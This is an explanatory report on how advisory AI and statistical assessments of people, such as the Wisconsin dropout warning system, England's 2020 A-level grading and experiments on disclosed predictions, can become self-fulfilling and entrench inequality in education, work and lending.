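# How AI assessments of people can make themselves true and entrench inequality in education, work and economic mobility

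## What a self-fulfilling assessment is and what the argument claims

Schools, universities, employment offices, employers and lenders use software to estimate how likely a person is to finish a course, find work, do a job well or pay back a loan. A self-fulfilling assessment is a judgement about a person that helps cause the outcome it predicts, because of how that person or other people respond to it. Critics argue that this software produces such assessments in large numbers, and that groups with worse past records end up with less help, fewer chances and even worse records.

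Denise, an invented student, comes to university from a school that taught no advanced mathematics, and she works twenty hours a week. In October the university's software gives her a 35 percent chance of passing calculus. Her adviser gives the last tutoring place to a student with a score of 60 percent, reasoning that it will do more good there. Denise gets no tutor and fails in December. The next autumn, the university's analysts update the software with her result and thousands of others, and students with backgrounds like hers now score a little lower than she did. Nobody lied or disliked Denise, and her failure matched her low score. The university cannot tell from its files whether she would have passed with a tutor.

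The AI systems discussed here are advisory, meaning they score, rank or recommend while a human formally makes the decision. That human may be the person being assessed, as when a teenager asks a chatbot whether it is worth applying to medical school. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should treat introducing such a system as a change of policy, not just as a new source of forecasts, and that a model can predict accurately and still leave people no better off, or harm them. The paper also notes that a few officials choose what to do with the scores, while the many people being scored can only respond, appeal or contest.

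### Merton's prophecy and its conditions

The idea is much older than AI assessments. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which makes it come true. His example was an imaginary bank that is sound but collapses because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right.

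Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination in the United States. Officials who believed Black pupils were inferior spent little on their schools (in Mississippi, a fifth as much per Black pupil as per white pupil), and politicians then cited the small number of Black graduates and physicians as evidence of inferiority. The argument about software is the same, with a score in place of the officials' belief.

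In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) doubts that the example is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs suspects that the belief in inferiority was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, and asks whether white officials would have paid for equal schools if they had stopped believing it. If they wouldn't have, the belief didn't cause the unequal schools. The same question applies to any score. If Denise's adviser would have passed her over anyway because of her school or her accent, the software only gave the adviser a justification for the decision and didn't cause it.

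A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, and the usual name now is a self-defeating prediction. If Denise had been given the tutor because of the 35 percent prediction, and had then succeeded with the tutor's help, the forecast of failure would have been false because someone acted on it to help her.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, set out four elements that a self-fulfilling prophecy needs. The first is credentials, meaning that someone has a reason to treat the prediction as credible. That reason need not be evidence and can be the vendor's reputation or an office procedure that calls for a score. The second is employment, meaning that someone uses the prediction. Third, the thing predicted must be sensitive to that use, as a student's performance is. The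 fourth is realization, meaning that the outcome comes about because of the use.

They drop Merton's condition that the prediction start out false. They point out that a careless bonfire still causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. By this standard, Denise's score fulfilled itself if she failed because she had no tutor, even if an illness in November would have made her fail anyway. But measuring the damage a system does means counting the people whose outcome it changed, which requires a comparison with similar people whose scores nobody used.

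### Accurate, and still the cause

A good track record does not show that a system can be trusted. King and Mertens illustrate this with a story about police captains whose crime forecasts have become random because of a software bug. One captain sends extra patrols wherever the forecast predicts more crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the forecasts seem to come true and the captain trusts them more. Another captain, who leaves patrol levels alone, soon notices that the forecasts are worthless. King and Mertens call the first captain's problem "errors without error signals".

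The same thing happens with tutors, and some made-up numbers help. A university has 200 students, each with a 60 percent chance of passing alone and an 80 percent chance with a tutor. It has 100 tutoring places. Its software is broken and hands out the labels "at risk" and "likely to pass" at random, 100 of each. On average, the results depend on who gets the tutors:

| Who gets the 100 tutoring places | Passes among the 100 "at risk" | Passes among the 100 "likely to pass" |
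|---|---|---|
| The "likely to pass" students | 60 | 80 |
| Students drawn by lot | 70 | 70 |
| The "at risk" students | 80 | 60 |

In the first row the software looks useful, because "at risk" students fail twice as often as the others. In the second its labels are plainly noise, and in the third they look backwards. Yet 140 students pass in every row, and the software changed only which ones. According to Liu and colleagues, most such systems get their reputation from checks of their predictions against outcomes. Here, the software does best on that check when its random label decided who got help.

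### The argument in five steps

Stated as premises, the argument that advisory systems entrench inequality goes like this:

1. The score is lower for a group.
2. Someone acts on it.
3. The action lowers the group's chances.
4. The result goes into the record as confirmation.
5. The cycle repeats.

The first premise can hold even when the software has no defect, because a group that has had worse schools will have worse results in accurate data. But this premise alone doesn't establish the argument, because people may ignore the score. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool suggesting the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely disregarded it.

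Critics probably take the third premise for granted most often. It fails wherever a low score brings an intervention (help given because of an assessment, such as tutoring, advising, training or a job interview) and the intervention works. The fourth fails if the organisation keeps a comparison group whose scores nobody uses, because the comparison shows the effect of using the scores. Cycles also sometimes stop. Merton reports that American bank failures averaged 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash and 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws. He had much more faith in changing the institutions that made beliefs come true than in talking people out of those beliefs.

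The argument can also be partly right. If only the first three premises hold, a group still loses out this year. If the fourth also holds, nobody notices. Even if all five hold, the gap need not grow forever. Researchers study what happens over many rounds mathematically, under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the population it predicts. The sections below test each case, from Wisconsin's dropout warnings to credit scores, against each premise.

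### Four routes from score to outcome

A score can help bring about its outcome in several ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

The most familiar is that other people treat the person differently, as Denise's adviser did. Lenders do too. According to the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom King and Mertens quote, a bad score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes insolvency more likely.

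Alternatively, the person being assessed changes their own behavior. Merton describes a student so convinced they will fail an exam that they worry instead of studying, and then fail. An advisory system might have this effect without a gatekeeper. If a chatbot tells a teenager that medical school is a long shot and the teenager never applies, no admissions officer has been involved. Rules that require a human to review each decision would not help, because the decision not to apply was already made by a human, the teenager.

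Sometimes a decision produces the data that confirm it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, gave Times Higher Education the example of a funder whose software finds that researchers with doctorates from certain universities do better, and which therefore favours them for grants. Véliz said "we will never know" whether the postdoc who got no grant might have succeeded. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes exist only for people who got the chance. When such data are used for the next round of predictions, they create a feedback loop, in which decisions based on one prediction shape the data for the next. King and Mertens add that a tighter loop can run without any new data entering the model, because the people using the same predictions grow more confident each time one comes true.

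Finally, an institution may record the assessment as fact. King and Mertens imagine a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and so marks the pupil's ordinary work generously. The pupil gets a higher mark without learning anything extra. Biggs would not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the pupil never becomes what the teacher expected. That seems fair as a definition, but the distinction matters less for inequality, because a university or employer usually sees only the mark.

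England did this to a whole year group in 2020. The government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to arrange another way to award A-level grades, which universities use to admit most 18-year-olds. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and a ranking of each class. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) explains that the exam boards kept the ranking, worked out what spread of grades the school should get in that subject from its results in earlier years, adjusted the spread for the current pupils' previous exam results, and assigned the grades in rank order. Classes of fewer than five kept their teachers' grades, because the statistics were too weak. A strong pupil could therefore lose a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020),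 the method lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.2 percent. It lowered 45.6 percent at further education colleges and 33.8 percent at independent schools, a difference that Ofqual attributed to small classes and to how generous the teachers had been. Pupils got these grades on 13 August. Four days later Ofqual backed down and awarded each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, and its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised to students who had received results for "exams they never took".

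Noden and colleagues looked at the 10.3 percent of candidates whose grades fell by three or more in total, and found no link between these falls and social background once they had allowed for the school and the subjects. This is only partly reassuring, because allowing for the school removes much of what people were angry about. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) records that schools' past grades carried known differences between groups, and that the regulators' own analyses found those gaps had not widened. A method that reproduced the old gaps exactly would also show no widening. Noden and colleagues say it is impossible to know which grade was right for any one pupil.

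### Errors, and two ways to lose

In England, the school's past results served as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know. Nearly every advisory system relies on proxies. An employer, for instance, wants to know about ability but has data on past hiring. Véliz worries about systems that use something as arbitrary as where people live. Even a proxy that predicts quite well can penalise a person for other people's history.

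A false alarm is a person who succeeds although the system predicted failure. A missed case is a person who fails although the system predicted success, and who may therefore have got no help. In the first row of the tutoring table, 60 of the 100 "at risk" students are false alarms and 20 of the 100 "likely to pass" students are missed cases. In the third row, the false alarms rise to 80 of 100 because the tutoring worked. A high false-alarm rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is underestimating people or getting them help.

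A group can therefore lose in two ways, and which matters more depends on what a low score leads to. When it leads to rejection, as in hiring or lending, the label harms the group, and people wrongly given low scores have the clearest complaint. When it leads to help, the label may still hurt or lower a teacher's expectations, but a group can lose more by being passed over, either because the assessment misses people who need help or because the help goes to people with better odds. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) uses a related pair of terms from Kate Crawford: harms of allocation, when a system denies people resources or opportunities, and harms of representation, when it demeans or stereotypes them. Madaio and colleagues argue that equal accuracy across groups resolves neither kind of harm. Several common measures of fairness also cannot all hold at once when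 the groups' underlying rates differ, so somebody has to choose which kind of error to equalize.

Some losses are hardly noticeable as errors. Structural invisibility is a working term for being unseen by people who could offer help or a job. It can happen because a system has no data on a person, or because it ranks them below the cut-off and no recruiter opens their file. It can also happen because a system treats poor odds as normal. For example, a school's software might compare each pupil with others of the same background and raise a warning only when a pupil falls behind them. If half of that group usually drops out, a pupil on course to drop out looks ordinary, so the software raises no warning and nobody contacts the family.

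## Experiments on whether an assessment changes the person assessed

Denise, the invented calculus student, never saw her 35 percent score, so it hurt her only through her adviser's decision. A score could also affect a person directly. If Denise had seen hers, she might have stopped going to lectures, much as Merton's worried student stopped studying. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run related experiments on whether pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them. Their results are a useful baseline for the recent experiments with software.

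### Pupils whose teachers expect more

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied laboratory rats whose performance seemed to depend on what their handlers expected, and suggested in an article that children might respond to teachers in the same way. According to *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015), Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, responded to the article with a letter offering to help if Rosenthal ever wanted to test the idea on children.

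Rosenthal and Jacobson gave the pupils at Jacobson's school an IQ test under a false name and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to make a leap in learning. They gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. At the end of the year the named children had gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others about 8, and the difference was largest in the youngest classes. Because the selection was random, Rosenthal and Jacobson concluded that the teachers' expectations had produced the extra gain.

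Their book, *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), made the front page of the New York Times before it came out, and critics soon attacked it. The most damaging criticism concerned the IQ scores. The psychologist Richard Snow pointed out that the test had norms only for scores between 60 and 160, and that five of the named children had changes that are hard to believe, including one from 17 to 110 and another from 113 to 211. Without those five, the named children have no advantage. Lee Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers University, reviews the dispute in a book chapter, *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, and finds that even at face value the study showed only "weak, fragile, and fleeting" effects.

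Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country, where the named pupils did no better than the rest. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviewed 35 years of this research and reported that only slightly over a third of the replications had found a statistically significant effect. That is still far more than the one in twenty or so expected by chance if there were no effect. But journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing, so the published effects are probably too large. Jussim's chapter *Teacher Expectations* lists the studies that measured teachers' ordinary expectations instead of planting false ones. Their average effect is 0.17 if every study counts equally and 0.07 if larger studies count for more, where 0 means no effect. The correlation between study size and effect size is −0.71, as one would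 expect if small studies were published only when they found a large effect.

One reason for the mixed results is that teachers can judge pupils for themselves. Raudenbush (1984) combined the experiments and found that the better teachers knew their pupils before researchers gave them the false information, the less effect it had. A teacher who has taught a child for months can weigh a software score against that experience, but a recruiter with 300 applications can weigh it only against the application. If the same pattern holds for software scores, they should have more influence when the person using them knows less about the person assessed.

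Jussim and Harber found that self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms do occur but are typically small, and that they "may be more likely to dissipate than accumulate", which weighs against the claim that the cycle repeats and the gap grows. Teachers' expectations match later results mostly because the teachers are right. But the review also says that powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups, the groups that critics of scoring software worry about. Jussim's chapter describes the evidence for this as limited and notes that studies conflict on whether these effects do more to help pupils or to harm them.

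### Estimates from school records

Experiments that plant false information show the effect of false beliefs, but most expectations are neither planted nor false. Economists have therefore looked for ways to measure the effect of beliefs teachers form themselves.

Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used the records of children in grades three to eight in North Carolina's public schools from 2007 to 2013. Each year, just after the state tests and before the results came out, teachers rated every pupil's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-level scale. The tests are multiple choice and teachers don't mark them, so a generous teacher cannot simply award a better mark. Pupils whose teachers rated them one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. (About two thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of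 the average.) Most of that difference exists because teachers know which pupils are good and rate them highly, rather than because of self-fulfilling prophecies.

Hill and Jones estimated the effect of teachers' expectations by using the fact that some teachers are habitually optimistic and others habitually pessimistic. They measured each teacher's optimism from the pupils they taught in other years, after allowing for those pupils' earlier scores and the teacher's record of raising scores. Then they compared the same child's results in years with more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised the child's score by 0.067 standard deviations, about a twelfth of the raw difference. That would move a pupil from the state's 50th percentile to about the 53rd. As a check, they ran the same calculation with the child's teacher for the following year, who cannot have influenced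 this year's test, and found almost no effect. Optimistic teachers might still differ from pessimistic ones in some way that the records don't capture, such as warmth, and the estimate would then include the effect of that difference.

If teachers underrated a whole group of pupils by half a level, a serious error on a four-level scale, the pupils would lose about 0.03 standard deviations by this estimate. That is one or two percentile places for a child in the middle. The loss also seems to fade, as Jussim and Harber concluded. Hill and Jones found that a teacher's optimism had no detectable effect on the child's scores a year later.

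The exception was the few pupils who had the same teacher two years running. For them, the first year's expectation had a considerably larger effect on the second year's score than the main estimate of 0.067, though the figure is uncertain because there were so few of them. These pupils may be the better comparison for software. Children usually get a new teacher each year, who forms a new opinion, but a score in a student's file can follow the student from one office to the next.

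Hill and Jones found no sign that Black or poor pupils respond much more strongly to teachers' expectations than other pupils do. The effect was 0.059 for Black pupils and 0.069 for white pupils, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that stigmatised groups are especially sensitive, at least for test scores in these grades. But a group with average sensitivity still does worse if people expect less of it. Hill and Jones cite research in which white teachers expected less of Black students than Black teachers did of the same students.

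*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) examines whether teachers' expectations affect students' chances of finishing college. It uses a national survey that followed American tenth graders for a decade and asked two teachers of each student whether they expected the student to complete a four-year degree. The student's family, ability and ambition are the same whichever teacher answers, so when the two disagreed, the difference must come from something about the teachers or what they had seen. Papageorge and colleagues treated each answer as the student's real chance plus an error, and found that students with more generous errors were more likely to graduate. The elasticity was 0.12, meaning that a 10 percent rise in the expected chance of a degree raised the actual chance by about 1.2 percent. The method is weaker if one teacher knew something true about the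 student that the other didn't, because the disagreement then partly reflects information rather than error.

The effect is again small, but it shows up years after the teachers gave their opinions, whereas the effect on test scores was gone within a year. This may be because children have many chances to catch up on a test, while a student who decides at sixteen or seventeen not to apply to college often doesn't revisit the decision. If so, whether an effect fades depends a lot on what the student was deciding at the time. Teachers were also too optimistic about students in general, and more so about white students than about Black students. Black students therefore received more accurate forecasts, which put them at a disadvantage because optimism seems to help.

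Adults at work respond to expectations too. Hill and Jones describe a study of French supermarkets by Glover, Pallais and Pariente, in which ethnic minority workers put in less effort when the rota happened to assign them to a manager biased against minorities. The manager then saw the worse work that a biased manager would expect.

### Borrowers who learned what software expected of them

In all of these studies, a person held the expectation, and the pupil or worker could sense it only through that person's behaviour. When laws require organisations to tell people about their scores, those people read the prediction themselves. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested the effect of this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*.

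The experiment was a game between two people who never met, an investor and a borrower. The investor had 10 units of money, worth ten cents each, and could keep them or give them all to the borrower. The experimenters tripled any money the investor gave, and the borrower could then send back any amount from nothing to all 30 units. The investor gained from trusting the borrower only if the borrower returned more than 10.

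All 566 participants in the main experiment played the borrower and began by answering a questionnaire. Bauer and Gill had trained a machine-learning model on 1,048 earlier records from a German university to predict, from twelve answers, whether a person would repay more than 10. The experiment had five conditions. About a fifth of the borrowers heard nothing about any prediction, which gave a baseline. In the other four conditions, borrowers learned that there was a prediction about them, whether it came from the model or from human experts, and whether the investor had seen it before deciding whether to invest. The experts were real researchers whose judgements Bauer and Gill had turned into a rule.

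Bauer and Gill asked each borrower how much they would repay under each of the two possible predictions, then paid out according to the real one. This showed how people would respond to a prediction that the software would not have made about them. The table gives the average repayment.

| Who made the prediction, and who saw it | Repaid if the prediction was "more than 10" | Repaid if the prediction was "10 or less" |
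|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Software; investor saw it | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Software; investor did not see it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts; investor saw it | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts; investor did not see it | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor saw the software's prediction, borrowers repaid about 11 percent more than the baseline if the prediction was high and 25 percent less if it was low.

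Bauer and Gill then tested whether accurate or inaccurate predictions changed how much borrowers repaid. They sorted borrowers by a survey question about how readily they return favours. Borrowers who looked generous by this measure repaid 13.73 on average with no prediction, but 9.49 (30.9 percent less) when the software had predicted a low repayment and the investor had trusted them anyway. Borrowers who looked selfish repaid 9.41 on average with no prediction, but 12.46 (32.4 percent more) when the software had predicted a high repayment. Predictions that matched the borrower's type made no significant difference.

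Calling these predictions "wrong" is slightly too strong, because the survey question is a proxy. In the baseline condition it correctly sorted only 63.4 percent of people into those who repaid more than 10 and those who didn't. The small effect of correct predictions is also not very surprising, since someone who was already going to send back 14 has no reason to change what they send on hearing that they will send back more than 10. Still, people in the experiment clearly moved toward labels that didn't fit them, in both directions.

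Bauer and Gill think there are two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. A borrower who reads "10 or less" takes this as a hint about what is normal, and repays less even when the investor never saw the prediction. The other is what economists call moral wiggle room, an excuse for behaving selfishly without feeling bad about it. If the investor saw a low prediction and invested anyway, the borrower can tell themselves that the investor didn't much mind about getting the money back. The borrowers' guesses about the investor fit this explanation. They guessed that the investor expected 12.56 back when there was no prediction, 9.14 when the software made a low prediction that the investor hadn't seen, and 5.79 when the investor had seen it. Once Bauer and Gill took these guesses into account, the predictions had no significant remaining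 effect on repayments. They admit that this isn't conclusive evidence for either cause, and mention others, such as a wish to prove predictions right or resentment at the software.

The source of the prediction mattered only when the investor had seen a low prediction and invested anyway. In that case, borrowers repaid 12.03 if the prediction came from experts and 9.13 if it came from software. A high prediction had the same effect whichever source it came from, and so did a low one that the investor hadn't seen. Bauer and Gill's explanation is that borrowers thought investors trusted experts more than software, so ignoring an expert looked like kindness and ignoring software looked like indifference. But investors rated the two as about equally accurate.

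This finding undermines the hope that human review will make scores harmless. A manager might hire someone whom the software rated a poor prospect and then tell them about the rating, as a disclosure rule might require. Critics of automated hiring want managers to do exactly this, but in the game, people in this situation fell furthest below the baseline. The situation wasn't rare, since investors ignored low predictions 15.4 percent of the time. As a simple remedy, Bauer and Gill suggest telling people that a score is only a probability and explaining why someone overrode it.

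The predictions also looked more accurate once people knew about them. In the baseline condition, given one borrower who repaid more than 10 and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 56.7 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. When borrowers knew their predictions and knew that the investor had seen them, this rose to 60.3 percent. An organisation that checked the model against outcomes would have seen a small improvement and might have trusted the model a little more, though the model was the same. This resembles King and Mertens's example of a police captain whose patrols made worthless forecasts look good.

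The design is open to objection because each borrower considered both predictions, one after the other. Being asked "what if the prediction were low?" straight after "what if it were high?" may suggest that the answers should differ. Bauer and Gill cite earlier work in support of the method, but some of the shift could come from asking each borrower both questions.

### Predictions that people could not see

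Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, asked whether an AI prediction can change what people do even when they don't know what the prediction is. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in the philosophy of choice.

The participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. Because the prediction is already made, the participant's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, and taking both always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. But a person who believes that the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find $3 in it.

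In the second and largest study, about 15 percent of participants took only Box B when they thought a random process had filled it, compared with 45 percent when they thought an AI had predicted their choice. Some participants first had a short chat with a chatbot, which Naito and Shirado had instructed to make them feel understood and to end by hinting that it knew what they would do. The chat made no difference, as 42 percent of these participants took only Box B. In all of these studies, the researchers had fixed the predictions in advance without using an AI. The participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy but still guessed that it would be right about 62 percent of the time.

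Another study used imagined situations, including a job search. A company has already interviewed the participant, used either an AI or a manager to predict whether they will interview elsewhere, and made its decision. The participant then chooses whether to accept an interview with a second company. Turning it down gains them nothing, since the first company's decision can't change. Across this and two similar situations, 10.6 percent of people gave up a free option like the second interview when there was no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had. Together with Bauer and Gill's results, this suggests that people respond to predictions about themselves in general. Software does not seem especially influential, but it can make many more predictions than a person can.

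The fourth study looks most like a self-fulfilling prophecy. In it, 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted and what they had won. For half of them the AI always predicted "Box B only", and for the other half it always predicted "both boxes". The predictions' overall accuracy rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the fifth because people adapted to them. Naito and Shirado say that this is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that someone who looked only at the accuracy might conclude that the AI was good at predicting people.

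The rise in accuracy came from the people for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". Their Box B was empty every time, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. They learned this, and by the fifth round only 30.6 percent of them were still taking Box B alone. Most people take both boxes when no AI is involved, so these participants were moving back toward ordinary behaviour but hadn't fully returned to it. In the other half, where Box B was always full, behaviour and accuracy stayed about the same. The study therefore shows people responding sensibly to a reward that the prediction controlled, rather than an arbitrary prediction drawing people away from what they would normally do.

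In real life, people may change their behavior because they notice that a prediction decides who gets a reward, even if they have no faith in AI. Someone who applies for ten jobs through software that always ranks them low, and gets ten rejections, may reasonably stop applying. An observer who sees that people with low scores rarely apply may then take this as evidence that the software correctly predicted a lack of ambition.

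### Working for an AI judge

An assessment can also change behaviour without making any prediction come true. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the others that a person would. Either way, a caption in the top 30 percent for its picture earned a $1 bonus, so beliefs about which judge was more lenient shouldn't have mattered.

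Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions in less time, with 251 characters per caption against 229 for the other workers. They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, against 10.4 percent for the others, which suggests they got more outside help, some of it from AI.

Whether their work was worse depends on how quality is measured. ChatGPT graded all the captions and gave lower marks to those written for an AI judge than to those written for a person, 6.05 out of 9 against 6.32. Human graders gave the captions written for an AI judge slightly higher marks, 5.07 against 4.97. But human graders liked long captions, and when Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both kinds of grader preferred the ones written for a person, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. So "more output of lower quality" is right if quality means quality for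 a given length. The outside help doesn't explain the lower quality, because human graders tended to give better marks to captions with pasted text.

An employer's records reflect how people work for a particular judge, so replacing the judge changes the records even when the workers stay the same. A model trained on captions written for human judges would be a little wrong about people writing for ChatGPT. If software judges one group's work and a manager judges another's, some of the difference between their records will come from the judge. The experiment did not test whether predictions make themselves true, because nobody had predicted anything about these workers. Almog and colleagues ran it in November 2024, and people who have since got used to AI judges may behave differently.

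### From a short task to a career

Laboratory experiments, unlike ordinary schools or companies, can give people wrong scores, either at random or in an imagined scenario, and observe what happens. Outside the laboratory, the person with the low score usually also has the weaker record, so it is very hard to tell which of the two caused the harm. Bauer and Gill's experiment shows that a score can change the behaviour it predicts. This had been in doubt, and people who build scoring systems often assume that it can't.

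The size of the effect in the game is a poor guide to how much a score would change Denise's result in calculus. Repaying 30 percent less takes one decision and no skill, whereas a discouraging score would have to affect her work over months of lectures, problem sets and tiredness, while friends and teachers encouraged her. King and Mertens's third condition, that the outcome must be sensitive to the use of the prediction, holds almost perfectly in the game but only loosely in a calculus course. The North Carolina results, in which a year with a more optimistic teacher moved students' scores by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, are a better guide to how expectations affect learning. Bauer and Gill also point out that contracts, reputations and the threat of legal action would limit how far people's behavior can move toward their scores.

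Some career decisions, however, resemble the laboratory task. A person decides alone, and often quickly, whether to apply to a university, drop a course or seek a promotion, and the consequences of that single choice can last for decades. If a discouraging score matters anywhere, it is probably at these points, and the study of college completion is more consistent with this than the studies of test scores are. The experiments with boxes and borrowers are also closest to the case of a teenager asking a chatbot about medical school.

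None of the software experiments tested the argument about groups. No one in them got a low score because of their race, class or school, and no one trained a new model on the participants' altered behaviour, so the first and last of the five steps are missing. Bauer and Gill's borrowers shifted toward scores that overrated them as readily as toward scores that underrated them. A gap between groups would therefore widen only if one group were underrated more often and another overrated more often. How often that happens depends on the particular system, as does whether teachers, caseworkers or recruiters act on its recommendations.

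The participants also saw their scores for a few minutes, played for a few dollars and had no way to appeal. A university that already scores its students could run a longer test without lying to anyone. It could show the real scores to a randomly chosen half of the students, hide all the scores from advisers, and compare the two halves' grades, course choices and graduation rates over four years.

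## Wisconsin's school dropout warning system

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, which oversees the state's public schools, introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS. It estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school within four years. Officials hoped that schools would spot pupils in trouble by about age twelve and step in. Schools received the scores for a decade, and a news site and a group of academics later checked what effect they had.

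The department originally wanted to send money directly to struggling districts and asked for $20 million to do so in 2011, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a 2023 summary of reporting by the news site The Markup. The governor, Scott Walker, refused and cut nearly $800 million from state funding for schools. The department then turned to software to try to narrow some of the widest racial gaps in the country. In 2022, 94 percent of white pupils, 82 percent of Hispanic pupils and 71 percent of Black pupils graduated on time.

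### Scores, colours and counsellors

Wisconsin's warning system gave each pupil in grades six to nine (roughly ages 11 to 15) a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide to the website where school staff looked up the scores. The software used more than 40 facts to decide which pupils were similar. Some described the pupil's record, such as test scores, attendance, suspensions and changes of school. Others were race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. The rest described the pupil's year group, including its size, average test scores and the share of pupils who were not white.

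Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils, each marked red, yellow or green. The department had set a cut-off of 78.5 and allowed a margin of error of about three points either side of each pupil's score. Pupils were red, or high risk, if their score was below the cut-off even with the margin added, and yellow if the cut-off fell within the margin. Everyone else was green. About 11 percent of pupils were red and 6 percent yellow.

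The main users were high-school counsellors, who sorted new ninth-graders by colour. The department recommended, but didn't require, that they look at the red pupils first. Counsellors know almost nothing about the pupils in a new year group, and the classroom experiments found that planted information influences teachers most when they know little about their pupils. The department did tell schools to treat the score as a starting point and combine it with their local knowledge. It also warned that pupils with a blank score, which meant there was too little data from the year before, could still be at risk.

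Schools got much less guidance on what to do about a red label. According to Liu and colleagues, the department never prescribed a response or systematically collected data on what help pupils got because of their scores. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" superintendent Sara Croney told The Markup.

### How often the colours were right

The main evaluation is *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which used the state's data on about 215,000 pupils in four year groups. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled yellow and just under 70 percent of those labelled red.

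At these rates, about 68 in a typical group of 1,000 pupils do not graduate on time. The system labels about 33 of them red, 10 yellow and 25 green. Those labelled green are the missed cases, and there are many of them because so many pupils are labelled green. About 77 of the 110 pupils labelled red graduate on time, so most red labels are false alarms.

The Markup found that the system was wrong about nearly three quarters of the pupils it predicted would not graduate on time, which is close to Perdomo and colleagues' figure. In a PBS Wisconsin interview, *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), the reporter behind the investigation explained that the department had deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms to miss fewer of the pupils who would drop out. This is reasonable if a red label brings tutoring, but not if it only lowers people's opinion of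 the pupil.

### Two findings about race that seem to conflict

In 2021 the department analysed internally whether the system was fair, and The Markup obtained a summary. The false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. This suggests that the software was too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic pupils. But Perdomo and colleagues found that its scores were more accurate for non-white pupils than for white ones, and that it underrated white pupils' chances the most.

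The two findings can both be true, depending on how the false alarm rate is calculated. The Markup's wording suggests a share of the pupils predicted to fail. A 42-point gap in that share is hard to believe, because Perdomo and colleagues found that white pupils graduated more often than non-white pupils with the same score, so red labels should have been wrong at least about as often for white pupils. The gap makes sense as a difference in the share of on-time graduates whom the system had wrongly predicted would fail, which was far larger among Black graduates than white graduates.

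An example with invented numbers shows how this works. It has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pupils, each of whom either is certain to graduate on time or has an 80 percent chance. More of the Black pupils have the 80 percent chance, because more of them go to struggling schools. The scores in the third row come from Perdomo and colleagues' charts, where white pupils who really had an 80 percent chance scored about 35 and non-white pupils with the same chance scored about 60.

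| | 1,000 white pupils | 1,000 Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to graduate on time (all green) | 900 | 500 |
| Have an 80 percent chance (all red) | 100 | 500 |
| Score of the red pupils | 35 | 60 |
| Red pupils who graduate on time (false alarms) | 80 | 400 |
| False alarms as a share of red pupils | 80% | 80% |
| All on-time graduates | 980 | 900 |
| False alarms as a share of on-time graduates | 8% | 44% |

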